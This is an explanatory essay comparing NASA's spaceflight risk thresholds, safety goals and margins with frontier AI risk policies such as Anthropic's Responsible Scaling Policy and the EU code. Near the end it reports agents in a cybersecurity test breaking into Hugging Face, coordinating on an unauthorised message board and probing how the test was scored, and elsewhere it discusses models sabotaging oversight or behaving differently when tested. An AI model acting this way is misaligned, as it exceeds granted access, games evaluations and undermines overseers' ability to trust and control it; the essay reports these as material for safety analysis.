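NASA (2023) moved the technical chapter of those rules into a separate standard, NASA-STD-8719.29, without changing any of the requirements. It did so because another NASA rule forbids technical requirements in the type of document that had contained them. NASA's experts had proposed many revisions to suit the Moon programme and commercial partnerships, but the agency left these for a later edition.

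The standard uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. A spacecraft *shall* meet probabilistic criteria derived from the goals and thresholds. Designers *should* use their knowledge and experience to deliver the "safest practical system" that accomplishes the mission within its constraints. This recommendation is close to ASARP but does not use the name. An engineer who read only the standard could reasonably conclude that meeting the numerical criteria was compulsory and seeking further safety was good practice.

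NASA's safety office has meanwhile worked on a broader framework in which ASARP has the same standing as the minimum level of safety. *Modernizing NASA's Space Flight Safety and Mission Success (S&MS) Assurance Framework* (Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues, 2021) sets out the proposal, partly in response to commercial contracts, under which a company designs and operates its own vehicle and NASA has less control over the details. NASA would state how safe the mission must be. The company would choose how to achieve that and submit an assurance case, much like the handbook's safety case, to show that it had succeeded.

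The proposal has two safety objectives, a minimum tolerable level of safety and ASARP (as safe as reasonably practicable). These do not include a long-term goal. Dezfuli and colleagues would check ASARP separately from the limits on risk, at successive reviews from the first concept to the detailed design.

| Document | Force | Threshold and goal | ASARP | Minimum without a number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
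| Human-rating rules (NPR 8705.2C, 2017) | Mandatory | Both | In substance, as a recommendation | No, for crewed missions |
| Technical standard (NASA-STD-8719.29, 2023) | Mandatory where the human-rating rules apply | Both | In substance, as a recommendation | No |
| Assurance framework (2021 and 2022) | Proposal | Minimum level, no goal among the objectives | Yes | Yes |
| Guidance on the framework (NASA/SP-20250002210, 2025) | Guidance | Cites the rule requiring both for crewed missions | Yes | Describes one that NASA later turned into a number |

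The 2025 guidance combines the two approaches. It keeps ASARP at every level of risk and leaves in place the requirement that crewed missions have approved thresholds and goals. Astronauts therefore still have a safety goal mainly because of the older human-rating rules. If NASA replaced those rules with a version of the framework proposed in 2021, it would need to add the goal back.

### Minimum levels without a number

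Dezfuli and colleagues argue that a minimum level of safety need not be stated as a probability. Their example is the original standard for station flights, which required launch and return to be at least as safe as on the last Shuttles. A condensed version of the paper with the same title (Everett, Dezfuli and Youngblood, 2022) gives a more general example: "at least as safe as previous missions of the same type". A company could meet this standard by showing that it had improved on the earlier missions, without knowing how risky its own mission or the earlier ones were.

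Such an argument can be stronger than a calculated figure when the new vehicle closely resembles the old one. Suppose a company adds a second valve to a capsule that has flown twenty times and changes nothing else. Engineers can examine whether the valve adds any new danger, and errors in their risk estimates for the rest of the capsule do not affect the comparison, because those parts are the same in both versions. Bill Gerstenmaier, NASA's former head of human spaceflight, trusted risk estimates more for comparing designs than for measuring absolute risk.

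The argument is much weaker for a new design. The last missions like an Artemis landing were Apollo's, but the Apollo lander was 23 feet tall, had no elevator and did not refuel in orbit. Nobody could show that Starship was safer by listing improvements, because it replaces most of the old hazards with different ones. Engineers would have to estimate the risk of both landers, although the comparison was meant to make a numerical estimate unnecessary.

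The choice of predecessor also matters. If NASA compared Artemis with the Inspector General's estimate of Apollo's risk, a landing mission with a 1 in 10 risk would barely pass, but NASA's actual limit is three times stricter. The comparison worked better for station flights because the Shuttle had become much safer over thirty years, so its final risk was a demanding standard for launch and return.

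Everett, Dezfuli and Youngblood suggested in 2022 that following established good practice may be a necessary condition of being ASARP, as long as companies can propose another way of achieving the same purpose. This is close to the position of Britain's Health and Safety Executive, and stricter than Everett's 2026 paper, in which engineers need only consider good practice. It would be a useful safeguard, because a company that met a weak comparative minimum would still have to justify leaving out a standard protection.

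### The case for limits set mission by mission

Dezfuli and colleagues define the minimum tolerable level of safety as the point below which the risk is too high to justify the mission. Setting this limit therefore requires considering what the mission is for, and they reject a single limit for all missions. They quote the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's 2013 report, which said that deciding how much risk to tolerate means weighing matters such as cost, national prestige, human welfare and ethics to see whether the likely benefit outweighs the chance of a mishap.

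A single limit for all missions would cause problems. If NASA applied the station threshold of 1 in 150 to every mission, it might never land anyone on the Moon. With a limit of 1 in 30, a vehicle making two routine trips to the station each year could be expected to lose a crew about once every 15 years.

The argument applies mainly to people who have accepted the risk for the sake of the mission. Federal launch regulations limit the risk of death per launch to 1 in a million for any member of the public and 1 in 100,000 for people working at neighbouring sites. For missions carrying nuclear material, a presidential directive sets a limit of 1 in 100,000 on the probability of an accident that exposes someone to more than 250 millisieverts. NASA may set stricter limits than these but not looser ones, however valuable the mission is, whereas the minimum level of safety for astronauts depends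 on what NASA hopes to achieve.

### The case against

A risk limit that depends on the mission's value can rise to match the risk of the design, because value is hard to measure and the people who judge it usually want to fly. Suppose NASA sets a limit of 1 in 50 for a landing, and the finished lander has a risk of 1 in 35. Managers who have spent billions of dollars on it could decide that a landing is worth more than they had thought, and raise the limit to 1 in 30, without learning anything new about the benefits of going to the Moon.

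NASA has already loosened a risk limit that a planned vehicle could not meet, when it replaced Constellation's 1 in 1,000 with 1 in 270 for station flights. Dezfuli and colleagues allow for this to happen again, saying in a footnote that if no valid solution exists for a mission's objectives and constraints, NASA would have to relax one or more of them to move forward. This is reasonable, since relaxing a constraint could mean spending more money or allowing more time, but they do not say that NASA should try those before it relaxes the limit on risk.

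It is not clear whether the limit for Artemis drifted. Press accounts of the audit do not say when or why NASA chose 1 in 30. Starship's estimated risk meets the limit, but that could be because SpaceX designed to it or because NASA chose it after seeing what the design could do. A dated explanation of the choice would let outsiders tell which happened.

Design rules can drift in the same way. NASA requires astronauts to be able to fly their vehicle manually in every phase of flight, and it disagrees with SpaceX about whether the lander meets this requirement. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* reports that auditors worry automation could become the only available way to land if the two don't settle the matter before the critical design review. SpaceX might then ask for a waiver. NASA granted one for Crew Dragon, but SpaceX had flown the cargo version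 for years by then and will have no such record with the lander.

The 2021 framework includes a partial defence against loosening the limits later. NASA would fix them at the requirements review, before engineers complete the detailed design, and later reviews would test the design against them. Mistry's remedy for drifting assumptions would strengthen this defence. She wants each assumption that affects crew survival to have a named owner, a standard of evidence and agreed events that trigger a fresh review. Under her approach, NASA would write down what it thinks the mission is worth and what could change its mind when it sets a risk limit. If the only later change was that the lander had turned out worse than expected, reviewers would have good grounds to refuse a looser limit.

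People who agree that a mission is valuable can also disagree about its risk. Michael Griffin, a former NASA administrator, wants Americans to reach the Moon before China's astronauts. But in testimony published by House Science Committee Democrats, he said that the plan for the first landing would not work and that, even if it could, its risk to the crew "should be considered unacceptable". He wanted NASA to cancel the plan and start again, and pointed to a different mission design that NASA had received in 2021.

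Griffin objects both that the risk is too high and that a better alternative exists. NASA could assess the second claim without agreeing on the value of a landing, by comparing the risk, cost and schedule of the two designs, as ASARP requires. That comparison is most useful while NASA is still choosing how to get to the Moon. Once it has paid for the landers, switching to a safer design costs far more and is easier to reject as impracticable.

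## Limits and targets in use or proposed for AI risk

Companies that build frontier models, the most advanced AI models, also have to decide whether a system is safe enough to use. They worry that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or could sabotage human control over later models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reserves the term "catastrophic risk" for the worst outcomes, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems.

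Nobody appears to have applied NASA's safety threshold and safety goal to AI by name. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contain rules that do some of the same work:

| Part of NASA's scheme | Nearest equivalent for AI | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Safety threshold | Capability thresholds; the EU code's acceptance criteria | What a model can do |
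| Margin for unknown risk | The EU code's safety margin | Chosen by the company |
| Safety goal | Goals in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap | Safety projects finished by a date |
| Duty to be as safe as reasonably practicable (ASARP) | Anthropic's promise to try to match competitors' better safeguards | Effort or cost, compared with a competitor's |

### Capability thresholds

A company sets a capability threshold by describing something dangerous that a model might be able to do. It tests its models for that ability and strengthens its safeguards when a model has it or comes close.

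In the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI published in April 2025, a model reaches the "High" level if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented new ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. A model reaches the first such level for cyberattacks if its help is enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale".

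Two of Anthropic's four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. One is whether a model could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make a known type of weapon, and the other is whether it could stand in for the few hundred specialists able to develop a new one. A third threshold covers AI systems that could sabotage the work of the organisations relying on them and so make a later catastrophe much more likely.

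The last threshold covers automated research. Anthropic's models meet it if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. For example, if computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in an ordinary year, the overall gain is ninefold. At double speed, one year would bring two years' progress, an 81-fold gain.

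### Why a capability threshold is not a probability of harm

A model's abilities are only one of several things that determine the risk. As an invented example, suppose ten groups a year attempt a biological attack, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and a model's help would raise that chance to 1 in 1,000.

| Situation | Groups that get the model's help | Chance of a successful attack each year |
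|---|---|---|
| No model, 10 groups | 0 | 0.10% |
| Model without safeguards, 10 groups | 10 | 1.0% |
| Safeguards that stop nine groups in ten, 10 groups | 1 | 0.19% |
| Same safeguards, 100 groups | 10 | 1.9% |

The model has the same abilities in the last three rows, but the risk in the last row is ten times the risk in the row above it. A company could not use tests of the model to determine which row it was in.

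A model can cross an early-warning threshold while the catastrophic risk from it is still low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access to non-public data when it reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 assessment of automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

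A model can also be dangerous without crossing any threshold if the danger is not on the company's list. Anthropic's four thresholds do not include cyberattacks or nuclear weapons. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research centre GovAI, Williams and Freund suggest that the company may think these are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

Companies rely on capability thresholds because abilities are easier to test than the number of would-be attackers or the strength of their motives. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed in 2024 that companies should instead start from a risk threshold, a direct limit on how much risk is acceptable. A company might decide, for example, that its model must not raise the chance of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points. It would then work out which abilities would push the risk past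 that limit and use those as its capability thresholds.

Suppose the model in the invented example may add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk. Without safeguards, the company could tolerate a model that raised each group's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000. With safeguards that stop nine groups in ten, it could tolerate a model that raised that chance to about 1 in 900. The capability threshold therefore depends on both the limit and the safeguards, and a company that skips this calculation cannot say how much risk its threshold allows.

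*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises the framework that contains the cyberattack threshold quoted above on similar grounds. It gives the framework 4 per cent for setting a risk tolerance, because each threshold only implies a tolerance and words such as "appropriate" and "acceptable" leave the decision to the company.

### The EU code's acceptance criteria and safety margins

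The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most advanced models. The Commission's code is a voluntary way to meet those duties. Signatories commit to setting criteria for acceptable risk, judging each model against them, and using the result to decide whether to keep developing, selling or using it.

Under the code, these criteria are usually tiers based on what a model can do, though companies may also use estimates of risk. At least one tier must be beyond the current model's abilities, so that the company describes the next danger before a model reaches it.

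The code contains no figure for acceptable risk. Each company writes its own criteria and must justify them. According to the law firm BCLP in *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies must reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months and send the EU's AI Office a report on a model before putting it on the market. An official there could challenge a weak criterion but has no common number to compare it with.

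Signatories to the code must also include a safety margin to allow for the model improving after testing, tests that miss some of what it can do, and safeguards that people get around. They should also consider how accurate similar assessments have been, much as NASA used accident records. But NASA's acquirer sets the margin for the builder, while under the code the company that wants to sell the model chooses its own.

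Anthropic once had a sixfold margin between its current models and the next capability threshold. It dropped the number in October 2024, saying that the science of testing was not mature enough to determine exactly how large the margin should be. That is a fair reason to distrust the figure of six, but the company still has to leave some margin, and outsiders cannot easily check a margin with no stated size.

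### Anthropic's 2026 policy change

Until 2026 Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* resembled a threshold that would stop a programme if breached. Its second version described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards would "keep risks below acceptable levels". This implied a pause if a model was about to reach the next capability level before the safeguards were ready.

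Anthropic removed that language in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. It argued that the danger to society depends on what every developer does, and that if one company paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separated what it will do regardless of its competitors, such as keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

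Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the automated-research threshold. If it has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

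Neither promise covers the situation Anthropic had in mind when it rewrote the policy, in which a close competitor has weak safeguards. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the promises don't cover, but it does not commit to doing so.

Anthropic's old commitment was weaker than it looked because, as Williams and Freund point out, a footnote allowed the company to relax its strict safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic now starts from looser safeguards and will tighten them if other developers do or if it has a clear lead.

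Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, accepted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. One reader replied that employees had described the policy as an explicit commitment and had told him to hold the company to it.

Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public promise to pause would have drawn scrutiny and perhaps the attention of regulators, and keeping it would have shown that the company took the danger seriously. They also worry that other developers will weaken their policies and cite Anthropic as an excuse.

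They nevertheless came to view the rewrite more favourably, because they had never thought a pause likely and preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also report Anthropic's argument that the old rules gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. NASA's analysts had a similar incentive to revise an estimate that just missed its limit.

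When Anthropic justifies going ahead by comparison with its competitors, it relies on marginal risk, the difference its models make to existing risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that AI companies increasingly accept risk on this basis, but apply it inconsistently. If five companies sell equally dangerous models, an attacker who loses access to one can use another. Each company can then truthfully say that withdrawing its model would barely reduce the risk, even though withdrawing all five would remove it.

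Anthropic has some protection against this. If marginal risk is a major factor in a decision to proceed, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the assessment. The company also promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms. So far it has expressed that risk in words. Misalignment is a model's pursuit of goals its makers did not intend. In its headings, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August describes expected harm from known misalignment as "low" and severe hidden misalignment as "very unlikely". One reader could take "very unlikely" to mean 1 in 20 and another 1 in 10,000.

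Outside reviewers can still test the reasoning. METR (2026) concluded in May that the company's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low.

### Crossing the automated-research threshold

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed, in a filing for its stock market listing, that it had met its automated-research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier Anthropic had written, with uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the threshold is met if Anthropic either observes or expects a doubling of progress.

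The announcement fits the argument that companies report more honestly when crossing a threshold does not force them to stop. It came less than nine months after Anthropic dropped the implied pause. But AI abilities were also advancing quickly, so the company might have had to make the same admission under the old policy.

At this threshold, Anthropic's policy requires the company to pursue projects such as stronger protection against theft of its models and comprehensive monitoring of its AI development, but it does not require a halt. The policy also requires outside review if the company has a highly capable model and redacts important parts of its risk report. It is unclear whether that rule already applies, because Anthropic's finding was about future models.

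On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei recommended waiting 60 to 90 days, and said the company might lengthen its own wait. He said that no safety incident had prompted the delay.

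The waiting period is a numerical limit, in days, on how fast AI can improve itself. It gives people time to study a new model, but a dangerous model will still be dangerous after 14 days unless they use the time to find and fix what is wrong.

### Targets without a level of risk

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap contains the closest equivalent to a NASA safety goal. The company sets public goals that it considers ambitious but achievable, reports whether it has met them, and replaces those it completes. It does not treat them as binding commitments.

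In February 2026, Anthropic was aiming to develop an internal method of getting past its own chemical and biological safeguards that was at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to try. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records a target date of 1 January 2027, "moderate confidence" of success, and completion on 6 October 2026.

Anthropic sets dates for its safety projects but no target level of risk, whereas NASA's goal for station flights sets a level of risk, 1 in 750, but no date. The dates let anyone see whether Anthropic is late, but the company could finish every project on time while the total risk rose, because its models might become more dangerous faster than the projects made them safer.

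Anthropic says it will try not to make a goal less ambitious just because it cannot meet it. NASA made no such promise before it replaced 1 in 1,000 with 1 in 270. But Anthropic judges its own progress and may change the Roadmap at any time. Williams and Freund suggest that it could also have committed to minimum staffing or spending for the goals.

### Duties to keep reducing risk

No frontier AI policy described here contains a full equivalent of ASARP. Anthropic's promise to try to match its competitors comes closest. Anthropic says it will make a "significant effort" to catch up if it has strong evidence that another company's safeguard reduces risk significantly more than its own, and if it could do the same at similar or lower cost.

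Like ASARP, this promise applies whether or not Anthropic considers its risk acceptable, but it is narrower in two ways. Anthropic compares itself only with what competitors already do, not with every practicable alternative, so the promise does not require a safeguard that every company neglects. Anthropic also does not have to delay a model while it catches up.

Signatories to the EU code commit to safeguards that make the risk acceptable. That wording alone does not require them to reduce an acceptable risk further, even if doing so would be cheap.

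*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) applies the British ALARP duty directly to software. It considers whether engineers should use complex models, such as neural networks, in safety-critical work, weighing the harm from wrong outputs against the benefits. It does not address catastrophic risk from frontier models or set a band of tolerable risk for them.

### Numbers borrowed from other industries

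Proposals for a numerical limit on catastrophic AI risk mostly begin with limits from other fields. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites figures from aviation and nuclear power to show what AI companies lack. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, a forum post researched with AI assistance, collects limits for buildings, reactors, aircraft and space launches to set an upper bound on AI risk. Its author argues that AI developers risk everyone's lives and get no second chance, so they should tolerate considerably less risk than engineers accept for a skyscraper collapse.

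| Field | Limit | Unit | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | 1 in 1 billion | Per flight-hour | Failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing |
| UK nuclear power, unacceptable above | 1 in 10,000 | Per year | Death |
| UK nuclear power, broadly acceptable below | 1 in 1 million | Per year | Death |
| US space launches | 1 in 1 million | Per launch | Death of any one member of the public |

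The nuclear figures are the closest to an ALARP band, with an upper and a lower boundary. *Open Problems* gives them per plant-year, but HSE uses the same two figures for the annual risk to one person. The difference matters for AI because a catastrophe could kill millions of people at once. A yearly risk of 1 in a million to each person could mean about 8,000 separate deaths a year worldwide or a yearly 1 in a million chance that everyone dies, and both would meet the same limit on individual risk.

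The choice of unit can also change how strict a limit is. An aircraft that flew continuously for a year at the aviation limit would have a risk of about 1 in 114,000, which exceeds the lower nuclear figure. If a company ran a million copies of a model at once and treated each copy's hour as a flight-hour, the aviation limit would allow a catastrophe about every six weeks. A yearly limit for each company, or for the whole industry, would not rise with the number of copies.

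None of these figures came from a judgement about AI. They show that other industries have agreed on limits for accidents much less severe than the worst ones feared from AI. That is a good reason to ask AI companies for a numerical limit, but it doesn't settle what the limit should be.

### Whether numbers should bind now

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* favours stating a number now. It recommends that a company set the most risk it will accept in each area, separate from its capability thresholds. Ideally, the company would express this limit as a probability and a severity, measured for example in deaths or economic damage. The paper acknowledges that the science of assessing AI risk is immature, but notes that a company that releases a model is already tolerating some level of risk. Writing the level down lets others object to it.

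Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argue that risk estimates should inform decisions but not yet determine them. They consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds mainly to help choose capability thresholds, and give them a more direct role if estimates improve. In the long run, they would prefer regulators to set the risk thresholds. Anderljung later served as a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU code, which also gives priority to capabilities while allowing the use of risk estimates.

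Anthropic prefers to require a strong argument for safety rather than propose a probability. It says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. Such an argument resembles NASA's safety case without the numerical claim. The company acknowledges that people may disagree widely about what counts as a good argument, and thinks outside bodies should eventually decide.

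Attempts to calculate the risk show why some people would wait. In the discussion of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, the makers of a set of models for estimating cyberattack risk acknowledge that relying on only two tests of a system's cyber skills is probably their main limitation. Some of the experts who supplied estimates thought a test had little to do with the attack step they were judging. The modellers plan to add more realistic exercises and records of real incidents. A commenter suspected that asking experts directly for the probability of a harmful outcome would work better than the model.

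These weaknesses make it hard to show that a system is just inside a limit, but they matter less if the estimate is far above it. If experts' estimates of the yearly risk of a catastrophe ranged from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20, the highest would be 50 times the lowest, but all of them would be above a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year.

In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur reports that Amodei now wants the law to let regulators block the training, internal use or release of a frontier model whose risk is unacceptable. Amodei's five principles, as Mathur lists them, include compulsory risk assessments and independent testing, but set no level at which a risk becomes unacceptable.

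## Whether NASA's scheme would work for AI

Applied to AI, NASA's scheme would require a numerical risk threshold, which Amodei's principles leave out, as well as a margin for what analysts miss and a duty to keep reducing risk. But NASA designed the scheme for vehicles that carry a few volunteers, have a single main customer and change slowly. Frontier AI differs in all three respects, and some parts of the scheme would suit it better than others.

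### Crew limits and public limits

Astronauts choose to fly and know that it is dangerous, but most people an AI catastrophe would harm have made no such choice. NASA's limits for crews are therefore the wrong model for AI, and its separate limits for bystanders are a better one.

NASA's *Range Flight Safety Requirements* (2018) limits the danger from falling debris, toxic gas and blast waves on each flight. It counts casualties, meaning deaths and injuries serious enough to need a night in hospital.

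| Group | Highest chance that any one person becomes a casualty | Highest expected number of casualties in the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001 |
| Staff essential to the flight or the site | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 |

A programme that expects to exceed these limits needs a formal waiver. Crew risk falls under the human-rating rules instead. If the chance of a fatal accident is 1 in 270 and the likely accidents would kill everyone aboard, each astronaut runs about 3,700 times the risk that NASA allows a bystander.

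According to the reference book *Risk Concepts, Metrics and Definitions*, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches, based its public limits on the view that launches should not expose the public to more than "normal background risk", the kind that people voluntarily accept in daily life. This reason does not depend on how safe rockets can be made.

AI would need both kinds of limit, because a limit on individual risk alone could allow a system that is expected to kill many people. Suppose a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe that kills a million people. It adds only about 1 in 8 million to the average person's yearly risk of death, which is below the 1 in a million that HSE treats as broadly acceptable. But the expected number of deaths is 1,000 a year, ten million times the expected casualties NASA allows per flight.

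NASA's collective limit would be unworkable if regulators copied it directly. It would require any system that could kill a million people to have less than a 1 in 10 billion chance of doing so, and nobody could show that a system met that requirement.

US launch law has a third rule that avoids this difficulty. *Safety criteria*, in the online edition of the federal regulations (eCFR), requires protection against a "high consequence event". The rule considers how many casualties to expect if a failure happens, however unlikely the failure is. If that number could exceed 0.001 for any reasonably foreseeable failure, the operator must be able to abort the flight or satisfy the regulator that the vehicle is reliable enough. An operator that relies on aborts must also abort when it loses valid tracking data and the rocket might cross a safety limit.

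An equivalent rule for AI would require a developer to be able to stop its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own), however unlikely it thought they were to go wrong. The developer would also have to stop them if its monitoring failed. Regulators could adopt such a rule now, because it doesn't require estimating the probability of catastrophe. However, it would work less well than a flight abort if someone had stolen a copy of the model, because the developer could not switch that copy off.

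Limits on public risk can loosen, as crew limits did. Before September 2010, NASA allowed 30 expected casualties per million flights for each of three hazards. NASA's *Armstrong Range Safety Risk Criteria* (2025) explains that the Range Commanders Council, a body of test ranges to which NASA belongs, replaced these limits with a combined limit of 100 per million because commanders already regularly accepted 90 to 100. The total rose by only a ninth, but a single hazard could now account for all 100, more than three times its old limit. NASA's Armstrong centre mainly tests experimental drones, whose only significant hazard is falling debris, and it kept the stricter limit of 30 per million.

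The organisations that ran the launches had set the limit to match their own practice, much as NASA set 1 in 270 to match the capsule it had in mind. This is a reason for someone other than AI developers to set the limit for AI.

### Who would judge the developer

NASA sets a limit, a company argues that its vehicle meets the limit, and NASA decides whether to accept the argument. An AI developer usually does all three itself. In November 2026, Kumari reported in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much of the safety testing still took place inside the companies that build the models.

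Developers have begun to give outside evaluators access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started to receive access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate.

The terms of this access are still in dispute. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that, as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI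 said that it did not seek to approve the full text but normally redacted confidential information.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements don't give them the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

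Embedded evaluators could do much of the reviewing that NASA does as acquirer. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims, much as NASA would evaluate a safety case. Everett, Dezfuli and Youngblood would have the provider propose the criteria for judging each phase of a project and argue that they are sufficient. The acquirer must accept both the criteria and the argument before work on that phase begins. An AI developer and its evaluators could likewise agree, before a training run, on what evidence would justify using the model inside the company.

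Unlike NASA, however, an evaluator cannot refuse the system. Apollo Research itself warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. Evaluators also do not set the limit on calculated risk. In NASA's scheme, the acquirer must prove that this limit leaves enough room for unknown and underappreciated (UU) risk, but no evaluator in these arrangements has that duty.

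A regulator could take on NASA's role. The FAA already does this for the public in commercial launches, setting limits that companies must meet to fly. A regulator might also be more detached than NASA, which accepted more risk with Starliner because it wanted both commercial crew companies to succeed. The main objection is that regulators know less than developers about frontier models. They could narrow that gap by using embedded evaluators' findings, provided that the evaluators report to the regulator as well as to the company.

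The launch regulations also require each operator to appoint a safety official who can examine every aspect of its operations and has direct access to the director who gives final approval. The director must address all the official's concerns. AI companies could do the same without a regulator.

### A goal for models that change every few months

NASA expects a vehicle to become safer as engineers fix the faults that flights expose. AI developers also fix faults in use, but they usually replace a model within months with a more capable one. Suppose a year of fixes halves a system's risk, but its replacement starts with three times that reduced risk. A company that began at 1 in 1,000 a year would be at about 1 in 300 after three replacements, further from any safety goal even though it had worked on safety throughout.

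Rocket history also gives reason to worry about constantly replacing AI models. Benjamin and colleagues found that about 28 per cent of the first few launches of new rocket systems failed, compared with 7 per cent of all their launches. If each AI model is effectively a new system, developers are always in the early, dangerous period.

But a new model can benefit from work on earlier ones. The Delta rocket began with few hidden faults because its engineers had replaced the parts that proved unreliable in its predecessor, Thor. AI developers can also carry over security, monitoring and procedures for responding to incidents. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself.

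But developers could not claim as much credit for this inheritance as Delta's engineers could. Benjamin and colleagues say that "scaling up" a satisfactory design beyond its designers' experience is a recognised cause of technical failure. Developers improve AI models partly by scaling them up, and a monitor that reliably catches one model's misbehaviour may miss the next one's.

A safety goal for AI should therefore apply to a company's whole operation, or to the whole industry, rather than to a single model. It also needs a deadline. For example, a regulator might allow a yearly risk of catastrophe of 1 in 1,000 now and 1 in 10,000 in five years. A developer could then release a more dangerous model only if better safeguards kept the total risk within the current limit.

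For spacecraft, a schedule based on the number of flights was better than one based on dates, because engineers learn mainly by flying. AI can become more dangerous as it becomes more capable, even if nobody learns anything about safety, so a schedule based on experience could leave the public exposed for longer.

### Estimating the risk that analysts miss

The margin would be valuable for AI because AI development involves new technology and time pressure, two of the conditions that make the margin large. Benjamin and colleagues consider it typical for complex systems with little or no operating experience to have a UU risk four times the known risk.

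NASA drew its margin ratios from accident records, and nobody has such records for catastrophes caused by AI. The ratios also assume a thorough analysis of the known risk, and current models of AI risk leave out a great deal. Even nine, the highest ratio NASA suggests, could therefore be too low.

Unlike rocket parts, AI models may also recognise a test and behave differently during it, which Apollo Research calls evaluation awareness. A valve that sticks in flight will probably stick on the test bench too, if engineers reproduce the conditions. A model that misbehaves only when it believes nobody is testing it could pass every test, so testers could calculate a low risk for a dangerous model.

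Given these objections, a regulator could not derive the ratio from evidence as NASA tried to. But leaving out the margin would be the same as setting the ratio to zero, which NASA reserves for systems with at least 125 flights. A regulator could choose four as a provisional minimum and require developers to justify anything lower.

### The 2026 incidents as precursors

Without catastrophes to count, analysts can study smaller failures. *An Accident Precursor Analysis Process Tailored for NASA Space Systems* calls differences between a system's modeled and actual behavior the leading sign of an underappreciated risk. The AI incidents of 2026 may provide such signs.

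In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's August investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

NASA has a method for learning from events like this. *Development of NASA's Accident Precursor Analysis Process* (Maggio, Groen and colleagues) describes three trials on Space Shuttle anomalies, the first in November 2007. Analysts identify the mechanism behind an anomaly and the more serious failure it could cause. They rate how likely the mechanism is to cause that failure, and how likely the failure is to have severe consequences. They also ask whether the mechanism could operate elsewhere or with greater force. The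 table applies these steps to the Hugging Face incident as an illustration.

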